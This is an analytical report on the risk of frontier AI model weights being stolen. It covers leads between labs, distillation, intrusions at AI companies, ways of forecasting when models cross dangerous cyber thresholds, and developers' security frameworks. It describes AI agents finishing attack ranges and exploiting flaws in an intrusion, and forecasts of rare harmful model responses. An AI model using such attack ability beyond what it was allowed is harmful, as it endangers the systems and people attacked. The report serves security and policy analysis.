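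Criminals can sometimes do without their own chips or stolen weights by taking over somebody else's account with an AI provider. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that Google's security researchers had seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and up to $1 million before the victim cut off access. However, a hijacked account gives access only to models that the provider offers to customers, with the provider's safeguards in place, and it stops working once somebody notices the charges.

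### How long is the lead?

Current estimates of the lead range from three months to about nine, and they don't all compare the same things.

| Estimate | What it compares | Evidence | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | Best Chinese and best American models | Dozens of AI tests | 6.5 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models and the best models overall | Benchmarks not named | 3 to 6 months |
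| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Benchmarks not named | 6 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware | Chinese and Western models | A projection, if copying becomes harder | up to 9 months |

The first figure comes from 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and publishes research on AI. It means China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. The others come from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which reports Mozilla's and Epoch AI's estimates but not their methods. Its nine-month figure is a guess at the effect of tighter chip controls and better protection against copying, so it deserves less weight than the measurements.

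Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combines a wide range of benchmarks into its Intelligence Index. Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 on it, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. Converting that 18-point gap into months would require a trend line for the index. The company had recently changed its methods, and Chinese models did slightly worse on some of the tests it added, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the choice of tests.

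These figures describe general ability, but a thief interested in one threshold needs to know the lead in one skill. Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, and late in the year 80,000 Hours still expected an equally capable Chinese model "within months". This suggests that the lead in hacking is longer than six and a half months, unless a Chinese company has such a model and hasn't revealed it.

If value rises steadily, the total advantage from a theft is L²/2, where L is the length of the lead, so doubling the lead makes the theft four times as valuable. If value instead jumps at a threshold reached on a known date, doubling the lead only doubles the period of early access.

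| Lead (L) | Total advantage if value rises steadily | Early access, crossing date known | Best expected early access, date uncertain by 3 months either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4.5 unit-months | 3 months | 0.75 months |
| 7 months | 24.5 unit-months | 7 months | 4 months |
| 9 months | 40.5 unit-months | 9 months | 6 months |
| 13 months | 84.5 unit-months | 13 months | 10 months |

If the developer is three months ahead of the thief and it is uncertain when the developer's model will cross the threshold, the thief gains very little by stealing it. By the time the thief can be sure that the model has crossed the threshold, there is a 50% chance that the thief's own programme has crossed it too.

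### Distillation as an alternative to theft

A rival can also narrow the lead through distillation, without stealing any weights. It sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, but distilling a competitor's model without permission is disputed.

Anthropic told the US Senate that operators linked to Alibaba sent Claude about 28.8 million queries through nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April and June 2026, according to *28.8 Million Queries* (Hoefer, 2026). 80,000 Hours gives a much higher figure, also from Anthropic, of more than 151 million messages in three months. The two figures may cover different periods or count different things.

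In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (Moon, 2026) names DeepSeek and Moonshot among them (see also Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). According to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique when US officials raised it in July. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments.

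80,000 Hours reports that researchers would expect China to be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that distillation closes roughly half of that gap, which would explain the observed lag of six and a half months. It compares the effect to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, which is four doublings. If each doubling shortens the lag by the same number of months, four times as many chips would close half the gap, which matches the think tank's estimate. This agreement doesn't prove the estimate, because the lead also depends on talent, data and research ideas.

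In this model, distillation and theft are substitutes. If American companies prevented distillation completely and their lead grew from 6.5 months to 13, a well-timed theft would give twice as much early access and, if value rises steadily, would be worth four times as much. Measures against distillation therefore make it more important to protect the weights.

Distillation is a poor substitute for stolen weights in two situations. First, a job that needs every step to be right may require skills that distillation doesn't carry over. Distillation can preserve selected skills in a smaller model, but the Straits Times, drawing on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, reports that it can't reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. Second, a rival can't distil a model without access to its answers. Anthropic has kept Mythos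 Preview out of general release, which makes its answers much harder to collect, but somebody could still steal its weights.

A thief who caught up with the developer by stealing weights would also have trouble keeping up. The thief would still have less computing power, and would no longer have a stronger model to imitate unless it kept stealing or the developer released a better one. It would therefore probably improve its copy more slowly than the developer improved its own models, as in the half-pace example.

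### What is known about actual thefts

No public report shows that anyone has stolen the weights of a leading closed model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters article, that there are few known cases of malicious actors stealing any model's weights. But thefts could have happened without becoming public, because a spy agency would try to hide one and a company that discovered one might keep quiet about it.

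Outsiders have repeatedly got into other parts of these companies. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* and Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) describe several cases:

- In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal Slack messages and took details about GPT-4.
- In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China.
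- In July, three researchers from Hacktron AI, a security company, reached OpenAI's main code repository in under 72 hours, using less than $3,000 worth of AI. OpenAI says that this repository doesn't contain the weights.
- In October, a security start-up called Cathedral reached meeting transcripts, salaries and Slack messages at Anthropic in under 12 hours. Its AI agents found flaws in business software that Anthropic buys from other companies. Anthropic says that they did not reach its code or weights.
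- Also in October, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room.

The claims that the weights stayed safe in the two intrusions of 2026 come from the companies themselves. Cathedral sells security services, so it has an interest in making the intrusions seem serious, and Anthropic accuses it of exaggerating the implications for national security. Even if the companies are right, the intruders reached places where staff discuss advanced models, and a spy might learn from those discussions which model to steal and when. Infobae argues that the laboratories guard their models heavily but use ordinary office software for everything else.

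The closest thing to a known theft of weights in 2026 happened at Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies and isn't a frontier developer. Greig reports two breaches in October, the first by a financially motivated criminal group. In the second, the intruders took datasets and what he calls "other AI-related data". The business publication Inc. Russia reports that Fireworks listed model weights among the compromised data. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* relays a Bloomberg report that the first breach exposed partially created AI models in some cases. Fireworks specialises in open models, so the weights may have been customers' adapted versions of models that anyone can download. Losing them could hurt those customers, but would give the thief little or none of the early access that comes from stealing a leading closed model.

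### Who fears a theft

American politicians and former officials have raised the subject of model weight theft throughout 2026. In April, two Republican senators, Jim Banks and Chuck Grassley, wrote to the heads of nine AI companies. Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (2026) reproduces the letter, in which they compare stealing weights to taking a finished product instead of a blueprint. They asked each company whether it could reliably protect its weights from Chinese spies, how many people had access to them, and whether it would tell the government about a theft.

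In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American counterintelligence had not kept up. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) quotes Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, as saying that a Chinese spy agency choosing targets today would pick the companies that build frontier models.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI on 30 September. Alper reports that Khanna asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to access their model weights, and for details of their defences. He warned that a theft by China could instantly erase the American lead in AI, and that a theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all humanity.

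Khanna's first warning is right about the day of the theft, when a thief with enough chips would have the same model as the developer. Whether the developer regained its lead would depend on how fast the thief could improve its copy. If the thief never improved it, the developer would move ahead again as soon as it had a better model, and after seven months the thief's own programme would have caught up with the copy.

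His second warning concerns a thief that has no AI programme of its own to help catch up. The thief would have early access only until somebody published an open-weight model with the same ability, and the harm would depend on what the thief did before then.

Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic became public less than four weeks after Khanna's letters. Inc. Russia, summarising a Washington Post article, reports that the speed of the intrusion surprised a senior Trump administration official, who reasoned that if a newly founded company could get in, Chinese organisations would have little difficulty. That fear is reasonable for Anthropic's business systems, but Cathedral's success there doesn't show how hard it would be to reach the weights.

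## Can the crossing of a threshold be foreseen in time to protect the weights?

A developer who wants to protect a model's weights before they become dangerous has to predict when that will happen. This requires estimating how fast benchmark scores are rising and what score would make a model useful for a particular attack. Forecasters have years of data on score trends but very little on that threshold.

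### Two unknowns in one date

If time horizons keep doubling at a steady rate, the wait is:

months until the threshold = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / current horizon)

Suppose an attack requires a horizon 16 times as long as today's, which is four doublings. At the eight-month doubling time AISI estimated in November 2025, models would reach that horizon in 32 months. At the 4.7-month doubling time it estimated in February 2026, they would reach it in less than 19 months.

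| Required rise in the horizon | Wait at 8 months per doubling | Wait at 4.7 months per doubling | Wait at 4 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 16 months | 9 months | 8 months |
| 16 times | 32 months | 19 months | 16 months |
| 64 times | 48 months | 28 months | 24 months |

An error in the doubling time shifts the predicted date more when the threshold is further away. The gap between AISI's two estimates of the doubling time adds 3.3 months of uncertainty for every doubling still to come. An error in the required horizon shifts the date by the same number of doublings however far away the threshold is. If the true requirement could lie anywhere within a fourfold range, the date is uncertain by two doublings, or eight months when horizons double every four months.

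The two kinds of mistake add up. If the required rise is between 4-fold and 16-fold, and the doubling time is between 4.7 and 8 months, the crossing could come anywhere between 9 and 32 months from now.

With faster progress, the possible dates for crossing the threshold span fewer months, but preparation is no easier because the time until the crossing shrinks in the same proportion.

The required horizon is hard to estimate partly because it depends on how reliable the model has to be. For a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the curves researchers have fitted to METR's data imply a 99% horizon of anywhere from 2 to 35 minutes, a range of about four doublings. For a use that needs 99% reliability, the choice of curve alone therefore moves the estimated crossing date by about 16 months at a four-month doubling time. An attacker who needs only one success in many tries would reach their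 threshold much earlier.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) instead bases thresholds on how much harm a model would add. It calculates harm by multiplying the number of attacks by the chance that each succeeds and the damage each success causes. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The paper describes its own figures for attack volumes and success rates as illustrative. A threshold derived this way is easier to debate than a phrase such as "severe harm", but it is no more certain than its inputs.

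### Counting partial progress

When a model gets partway through a task, that is some warning that a later model will finish it, but the warning can be short. On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Mythos Preview finished the attack about two months later.

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a more systematic version, the milestone method, in 2024. A tester divides a task into stages, starts the agent at the beginning of each one and multiplies the success rates. If an agent succeeds 30% of the time at each of four stages, its estimated chance of finishing the task is 0.8%. A tester would need about 120 full runs, on average, to see one complete success, but a few dozen runs of each stage are enough for a rough estimate.

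*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, 2024) found that the method underestimates the true success rate on many realistic tasks, because agents don't always follow the route the tester laid out. A second method, in which a human expert helps the agent choose its next action, underestimated the rate on every task, and by more. Underestimates are dangerous for anyone guarding weights, because a model could cross the threshold before they expect it to.

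The method must also handle stages at which the agent never succeeds. Suppose a tester runs an agent ten times at each of four stages and it fails all 40 times. An agent with a true success rate of almost 9% at every stage would still produce such a record about 2.5% of the time. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) worked out from such a record how many attempts an attacker could make before the risk of a complete success might exceed 1%. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the limit is at least 169 attempts at individual stages. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the limit is only 10.

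A simpler calculation shows why the two cases differ so much. An agent has to pass four stages, with a 10% chance of success on each attempt and 20 attempts in total. If it keeps its progress after a failure, it needs any four successes and finishes 13% of the time. If it has to start again after each failure, it needs four successes in a row and finishes about 0.15% of the time. An intruder who still has a foothold in the network after a failed step is like the agent that keeps its progress, while one whom the defenders throw out is like the agent that starts again.

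These guarantees also assume that there is no other route to the goal. That assumption would have failed on Zero Energy, where the models found a route nobody had planned. The guarantees further assume that success from a prepared starting point is at least as likely as success in a real attack. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the test itself can't check this.

### Measuring success rates close to zero

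Repeated sampling can reveal improvement long before an ordinary test does. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, which introduced the PassUntil method, used repeated sampling to measure success rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 in a series of models trained with 0.03 billion to 1.5 billion parameters. The researchers then extrapolated from these results to predict the performance of a model with 2.4 billion parameters.

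| Task | Predicted success rate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs, first series | 5.99% | 5.99% |
| Writing short programs, second series | 4.40% | 4.28% |
| Working out dates | 0.352% | 0.346% |
| Naming films from emoji | 0.311% | 0.261% |

Three of the four predictions were within 3% of the true value, and the fourth was 19% too high. But the largest model had only 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest. The researchers increased the training text in proportion, so training the largest model took about 2.6 times as much compute. At the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Ord cites, an increase of that size takes about seven months.

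On five of eight tests of learning unusual patterns from examples, success departed from the expected curve and rose faster and faster as the models grew. The researchers could fit a curve to these results afterwards but did not claim to predict them. They suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, with a weak one determining the early results and a stronger one taking over later. If so, even careful measurements of small models could produce a forecast that puts the crossing of a threshold much too late.

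Sampling on this scale is also expensive for long tasks. A median run of Zero Energy with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, so 10,000 attempts would cost about $1.7 million. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling* (2025) addresses part of this problem. It finds that the standard ways of extrapolating from a few attempts to many predict poorly when data are limited, and proposes using a better statistical model and devoting more of the attempts to the hardest problems.

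#### Extrapolating rare behaviour

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, ask a related question: if a small test finds nothing, what will happen when people send the same model far more requests? For each request, they measure the probability p that the model responds in a harmful way. They then look at how the highest p in a sample grows with the number of requests, n. In the extreme tail, it roughly follows this rule, where a and b are constants:

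−ln(p) = a × n^(−b)

Suppose the most effective of 10 requests has a one-in-a-million chance of working, and the most effective of 100 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. If p is the chance of working, −ln(p) has fallen by a third. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests, the most effective of 1,000 will work about once in 460 tries, and the most effective of 10,000 about once in 60.

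Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 requests from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with 72% across all sample sizes. The forecasts were too low about a third of the time, while a simpler method's were too low 72% of the time.

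This forecasts heavier use of an existing model and does not predict when a better model will arrive. It is still relevant to theft, because whoever holds the weights can try as many requests as their computers allow, and no company can cut them off. A thief might therefore easily obtain a behaviour that is too rare to matter in a short test.

### Training a weaker model to show an ability early

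Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, try to predict an ability from models that don't have it yet. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on examples of one task. They found that fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a higher pre-training loss, meaning at an earlier and weaker stage, than models that saw only a few examples in the prompt. The more examples they used, the earlier the ability appeared:

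loss at which the ability appears = k × (log of the number of examples)^α + C

The researchers fine-tuned weak models on different numbers of examples and fitted the constants k, α and C to the results. They then extrapolated the curve back to the few examples that fit in a prompt to forecast when an ordinary model would acquire the ability.

They made the forecasts from saved checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open model with 3 billion parameters, and checked them against versions with 7 billion and 13 billion. On all four tests, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then withheld the strongest checkpoints to find out how far ahead the method could forecast. The last column again assumes that compute grows fivefold a year.

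| Test | How much more compute the ability needed | Equivalent warning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times | 11 months |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 3.9 times | 10 months |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times | 6 months |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times | 5 months |

Snell and colleagues compare this with OpenAI's work on GPT-4, which predicted some results from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that would give more than four years' warning. But OpenAI could make these predictions only for abilities that the smaller models already had to some degree.

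The researchers also tried their method on APPS, a harder coding test that the three Llama 2 models they used almost completely failed. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 billion to 500 billion. Nobody can check this prediction because Meta never trained a Llama 2 model of that size.

For security planning, fine-tuning has the advantage over the other methods that it directly measures what a stolen model might be worth after some further work, since a thief could fine-tune it too. Its main weakness is that it may not carry over to long attacks. Snell and colleagues caution that fine-tuning may help less where an agent has to combine many skills, as it does on a cyber range.

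Another option is to find an easier task that predicts performance on the harder one. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes work that forecasts an ability from results on simpler tasks, chosen because they correlate strongly with that ability. The forecasts were less accurate for abilities that appear late, but still had some value. Irregular's single-skill hacking exercises are an obvious candidate for the easier task, although GPT-5.6 Sol did well on most of them and still failed every run on Zero Energy.

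### How forecasters have done

People can also combine all this evidence by judgment. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for subject experts and for superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier questions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compares their forecasts with what happened. Four questions concerned AI: scores on three benchmarks by mid-2025, and whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. The experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. For the gold medal alone, the figures were 8.6% and 2.3%.

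In a later study by FRI, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the typical expert expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

AISI had better data than almost any other forecaster, yet it wrongly expected Zero Energy to outlast the models of 2026, as Engadget reported.

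These are only a few questions, and they aren't independent, since one burst of progress can make many forecasts wrong at once. But all the errors were in the same direction, so a developer who plans security around the median forecast should expect to be late more than half the time, unless forecasters have since corrected for this.

### What it takes to protect weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, list 38 ways to steal weights. They define five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop.

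| Security level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Any large company could follow some of RAND's recommendations, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, screening for insider threats and hiring skilled outsiders to attempt a theft. For the highest security levels, RAND also recommends completely isolated networks for work on the weights, hardware that can run a model without releasing its weights, and physical limits on how much data can leave the building.

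The limits on data transfer are effective because weights are large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it over a connection that carries 10 kilobytes a second would take more than three years.

RAND estimated that the strongest protections would take about five years to develop. The table shows how early a developer has to start if horizons double every four months throughout.

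| Time needed to build the protection | Doublings in that time | Horizon when work must start, as a share of the dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3 | 1/8 |
| 2 years | 6 | 1/64 |
| 5 years | 15 | about 1/33,000 |

If models became dangerous once they could handle 40-hour tasks, a developer who needed five years to protect the weights would have to start when models could handle tasks of about four seconds. None of the early signals gives nearly that much warning. Fine-tuning gave 5 to 11 months, which might be enough to restrict access or move the weights to fewer machines, but not to design new hardware.

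The weights may also need protection before the crossing. In the theft model with a seven-month lead, a thief who can improve a copy at half the developer's pace still gains some early access from weights stolen up to seven months before the crossing. The developer therefore needs almost two more doublings of warning.

### What developers have promised

Developers' safety frameworks generally use "if-then" rules, under which the company will apply a certain level of protection if a model reaches a certain capability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's approach. The company tests for dangerous capabilities and introduces protections once it finds them. It prepares those protections in advance, using forecasts of when a model will reach the threshold.

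Whether a crossing can be foreseen in time depends on what Shah and colleagues call approximate continuity, the assumption that general ability won't jump far ahead of gradual increases in inputs such as compute and research effort. They don't assume that progress will be slow in calendar time, and they consider it plausible that AI will speed up its own development. This matters for weight security because building a secure data centre takes calendar time. The assumption also covers only general ability, while a thief may care about one skill.

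The three leading companies apply the approach differently, according to the versions that Anterola and colleagues compare:

- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two cyber thresholds. A model reaches High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal. High requires safeguards before release, and Critical requires them during development too.
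- Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 has one cyber threshold, which a model reaches if it gives attackers enough help to cause additional harm on a severe scale. A separate threshold, for models that substantially speed up AI development, calls for security level 3 on a scale based on RAND's.
- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold. Version 2.2 left the question open, and version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped the category. Version 3.2 has a threshold for AI research, which the company reaches if progress doubles and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason.

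Mythos Preview, the first model to finish AISI's range, therefore crossed no formal cyber threshold at Anthropic. Its weights still came under the stricter security rules that Anthropic had adopted in May 2025, when it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people make chemical or biological weapons.

OpenAI's High threshold leaves a different gap. Its rule applies to release, but a thief can take a finished model before then, so the rule does little to protect the weights unless the safeguards are ready when training ends.

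In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, though for a version of its framework older than 3.0. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often promise to develop protections without specifying them, and that phrases such as "as appropriate" leave the important decisions open. This is a serious weakness when protections take longer to build than the warning period lasts. The scores cover only what the companies have written down, so their actual security may be better or worse.

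### An alarm based on the speed of progress

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a public trigger that outsiders could check. It is meant for automated AI research, but a model that sharply accelerates research would also be one of the most valuable to steal. They start from OpenAI's threshold for such research, a generational improvement in a fifth of the usual time, sustained for several months. Their trigger fires if a company's ECI score rises at least five times as fast as its earlier trend over at least three months:

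rate = (new model's score − earlier model's score) / years between them

The trigger requires rate / baseline rate ≥ 5.

They tried it on Mythos Preview, using Anthropic's own version of the index. They took the baseline from Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were 16 points and 357 days apart, or 16.4 points a year.

| Mythos Preview compared with | Gain in score | Days between releases | Points a year | Multiple of the baseline |
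|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16 | 134 | 43.6 | 2.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9 | 61 | 53.9 | 3.29 |

Only the first comparison covers the required three months, and neither comes close to five months. Mythos Preview scored 161 but would have needed about 175 to set off the alarm.

The bar is very high. Five times the trend for three months means 15 months of progress in three, which puts a company a year ahead of the trend. Mythos Preview made almost 12 months of progress in a little over four, so it was about seven months ahead. Even the doubling that METR tentatively found at Anthropic in October would be far below the bar. Anterola and colleagues chose the bar because it is compatible with all three companies' own thresholds, and they present it as a minimum.

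A high bar prevents most false alarms. A three-point error in one model's score changes the rate measured over three months by only about 0.7 times the baseline. With a bar of two times the baseline instead of five, Mythos Preview would have set off the alarm, but a large increase in training compute or a company catching up with its rivals might also set it off.

As a warning for weight security, the trigger has a more basic problem that no choice of bar would solve. It responds to the speed of progress, not the level reached, so a company that improves at its usual rate will eventually cross every threshold without setting it off. The trigger is also backward-looking, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge, because it needs the score of an existing model. If the company delays publishing that score, the warning comes even later.

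For cyber risk, they propose a threshold that does depend on the level, based on complete runs of The Last Ones. Mythos Preview would have been the first model to register on it. But a model that completes a run already has the ability, so a thief who steals its weights at that point gets the ability too.

### Whether to protect weights early

No method described here can predict to within a few months when AI systems will cross a threshold in usefulness, and the strongest protections take years to build. A developer who wants those protections in time has to start building them before there is a clear sign that the threshold is near. The objection to starting early is that the protections cost money and slow down research, perhaps for years before they are needed.

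A developer can weigh the slowdown from strict security against the lead that security protects. Suppose strict security makes research 10% slower. Over a year, the developer loses about 1.2 months of progress, or 17% of a seven-month lead. If a theft would eliminate the whole lead, security has to lower the chance of a theft that year by 17 percentage points to make up for the slowdown, counting only the effect on the lead. Strict security could therefore be worthwhile against a determined state, but it would not be against a rival who is unlikely to attempt a theft.

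Developers can lose less research time by building protections early and switching on the most disruptive ones later. An isolated network mainly costs money to build, but work slows down once every researcher has to use it. Shah and colleagues favour secured interfaces that let staff do their usual work without direct access to the weights, which would reduce the disruption further. The early signals are more useful under this plan, because a few months' warning is enough to switch on protections that already exist.

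The date by which protection should be ready depends on how bad a theft would be. Suppose that it costs S a month to run, and that without it there is a chance q of a theft each month once the model has crossed the threshold, causing harm H. Being ready a month too early wastes S. Being a month too late costs qH but saves S. The total expected cost is lowest if the developer is ready on the date when:

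chance that the threshold has already been crossed = S / (q × H)

As an invented example, assume that security costs $50 million a month, the weights have a 2% chance of being stolen each month, and a theft after the threshold is crossed would do $10 billion of harm. The expected harm after the crossing is then $200 million a month, so security is worth its cost once the chance that the threshold has been crossed reaches 25%. If the crossing is equally likely at any time between 9 and 32 months from now, that happens in about 15 months. Protection that takes two years to build would be about nine months late even if work started today.

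However, a company may not pay for all the harm, since much of it would fall on the owners of the networks the thief attacks. If the company expected to bear only $3 billion of the $10 billion, then by the same formula it would do best to wait until the chance was 83%. Its protection would then be ready in about 28 months, 13 months later than would be best for everyone.
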